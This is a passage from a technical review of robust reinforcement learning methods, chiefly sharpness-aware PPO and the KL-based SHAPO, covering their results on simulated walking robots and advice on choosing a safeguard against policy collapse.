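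The results on walker2d and hopper are promising so far, but the explanation for them is weak. Anyone who tries the method should measure the finished policy's post-update returns, because the penalty isn't guaranteed to keep them steady.

### Training for the worst nearby policy

Sharpness-aware methods look for policies whose neighbours also perform well. Lee and Yoon added this idea to PPO. Their objective is

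max over θ of [ min over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of J(θ + v) ]

where v is a change to the weights, ‖v‖ its length and ρ the radius of the neighbourhood. Suppose one policy returns 3,000 but has a neighbour within distance ρ that returns 500, while another returns 2,800 and has no neighbour below 2,700. Ordinary training prefers the first policy, and this objective prefers the second.

Finding the true worst neighbour would take far too many rollouts, so the algorithm approximates it:

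1. Compute the gradient g of PPO's objective at θ.
2. Move a distance ρ in the opposite direction, to θ − ρ·g/‖g‖, where the objective should be lower.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to θ and apply the second gradient there.

The modified PPO needs two gradient computations instead of one, but no extra episodes. On the hopper, it took 590 seconds to reach an average return of 3,000, compared with 547 for ordinary PPO, but needed 15% fewer environment steps. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), which trains a second agent to disturb the robot, took 2,411 seconds.

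The modified policies did much better under heavier torsos and noisy actions, partly because they were better to begin with. On the undisturbed halfcheetah, they returned about 6,500, compared with 4,800 for ordinary PPO. RARL did nearly as well when only the mass changed. With a 20% heavier torso, its walker2d policy lost 50 points out of 4,393. But noisy actions cut its return from 4,020 to 764, less than half of what the sharpness-aware policy got under the same conditions.

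Lee and Yoon also tried the method with TRPO, but those results are less trustworthy. All twelve mass and friction figures for ordinary TRPO are identical to those for ordinary PPO, which must be an error. Only the action-noise results can count as separate evidence, and they favour the sharpness-aware version.

The results depend heavily on the radius ρ. On the hopper, 0.01 worked best, 0.005 brought little benefit, and 0.05 made training unstable, although one passage in the appendix contradicts this by calling 0.05 the best value. The walker2d experiments used 0.008. The policy network has about 10,000 weights, so an update that moved each weight by the full learning rate of 0.0003 would cover a distance of about 0.03. Most updates are shorter, but some could carry the policy outside the region that the method tries to make safe.

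Besides the gap described earlier, Lee and Yoon's proof that flatness implies robustness relies on narrow assumptions. It assumes that actions are drawn from a Gaussian of fixed width and that the return is exactly constant within the neighbourhood.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the last assumption and allows the return to fall by a limited amount. But it analyses single decisions, such as one reply to one prompt, and assumes that the reward varies smoothly with the action. Its analysis therefore doesn't cover walking robots, because a walking episode contains up to a thousand linked decisions and can end abruptly with a fall.

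### Measuring the neighbourhood by behaviour

Distance in weights is a crude measure, because the same small change can be harmless in one weight and alter the whole gait in another. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, therefore define the neighbourhood by average KL divergence, as TRPO does for its steps. Their method moves to the policy that should be worst within a small KL limit δ, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original policy. The temporary change in the weights is

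v = −√(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g

where the Fisher matrix F describes how strongly each combination of weights affects the action probabilities.

For example, suppose a policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, and one action falls three standard deviations from the mean. With δ = 0.005, the formulas make the gradient about 30% larger if the action was bad and 24% smaller if it was good, so rare mistakes count for more than rare successes.

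Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, with five seeds each. In two tasks, a robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In the other two, the ant and walker2d robots had to run without falling. SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every task. On ant, it also shortened the tail of high-cost episodes. On walker2d, where each fall adds one to the cost, the 95th percentile of the cost stayed near one, so roughly one episode in twenty or more still ended in a fall.

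Measuring the neighbourhood by KL divergence worked better than by distance in the weights. Applying a sharpness-aware update only to the critic didn't make exploration safer and could increase the cost. The whole method lengthened a training run of 10 million steps from 85 to 100 minutes.

With ordinary PPO, SHAPO helped on ant and walker2d but made little difference on halfcheetah. Mani and colleagues attribute this to halfcheetah's lack of a fall rule, which they say leaves it without a meaningful tail of low returns. This explanation fits poorly with the 2023 experiments, in which halfcheetah policies did collapse after single updates.

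Both sharpness-aware methods estimate the worst direction from one gradient without running the neighbouring policy, so they can't detect a sudden drop in reward a short distance away. A more accurate gradient wouldn't necessarily help. *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion* (2024) combines sharpness-aware training with differentiable simulators, which can calculate gradients directly from the physics, and reports that the policies generalise better. But *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* notes that ending episodes after a fall makes such gradients less useful. When a walker is just inside the tilt limit, the gradient doesn't reflect the reward the walker would lose by crossing it.

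Neither Lee and Yoon nor Mani and colleagues measured the left-tail probability (LTP) of their policies. Measuring it would be easy, since it takes only about 1,000 trial updates and rollouts per policy and no further training. It would show whether flatter policies collapse less often after an ordinary update.

### Which safeguard to use

Nobody has compared all of these methods on the same policies, so the choice depends mostly on the resources each one needs and what it can detect.

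- **Cheap, fast simulator.** Train with PPO or TRPO and add SHAPO or Lee and Yoon's method, which cost little. Save policies along the way and measure the LTP and mean return of the best ones. Use the CVaR test only for the last updates, where a few dozen decisions are affordable. TD3 users can't use a KL limit, so they have more reason to rely on saved policies and late testing.
- **Expensive simulator.** Avoid the CVaR test, since even one decision may take thousands of episodes. A sharpness-aware update needs no extra episodes, so it is the natural first choice. The kurtosis penalty is equally cheap in simulation but less well understood. Save the available test episodes for comparing a few finished policies.
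- **Physical robot.** Do as much training and testing as possible in simulation, and vary the mass, friction and motor noise there. If the robot has to keep learning after deployment, use a tight KL limit, keep a copy of the last good policy and go back to it if the average return drops. Reward profiling with a few supervised episodes is much more realistic here than estimating the worst tenth of outcomes, but it will miss rare failures.
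- **Finished policy that needs hardening.** First ask what it has to withstand. If its weights will never change again, sensitivity to the next update matters only as a possible sign of other weaknesses, and tests with the expected disturbances are more informative. If more training will follow, compare saved policies first and then try the CVaR test from the steadiest one, with a floor under both CVaR and mean return. For language models, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead builds this protection into training, by optimising reward over a KL neighbourhood so that the policy stays stable under later fine-tuning.
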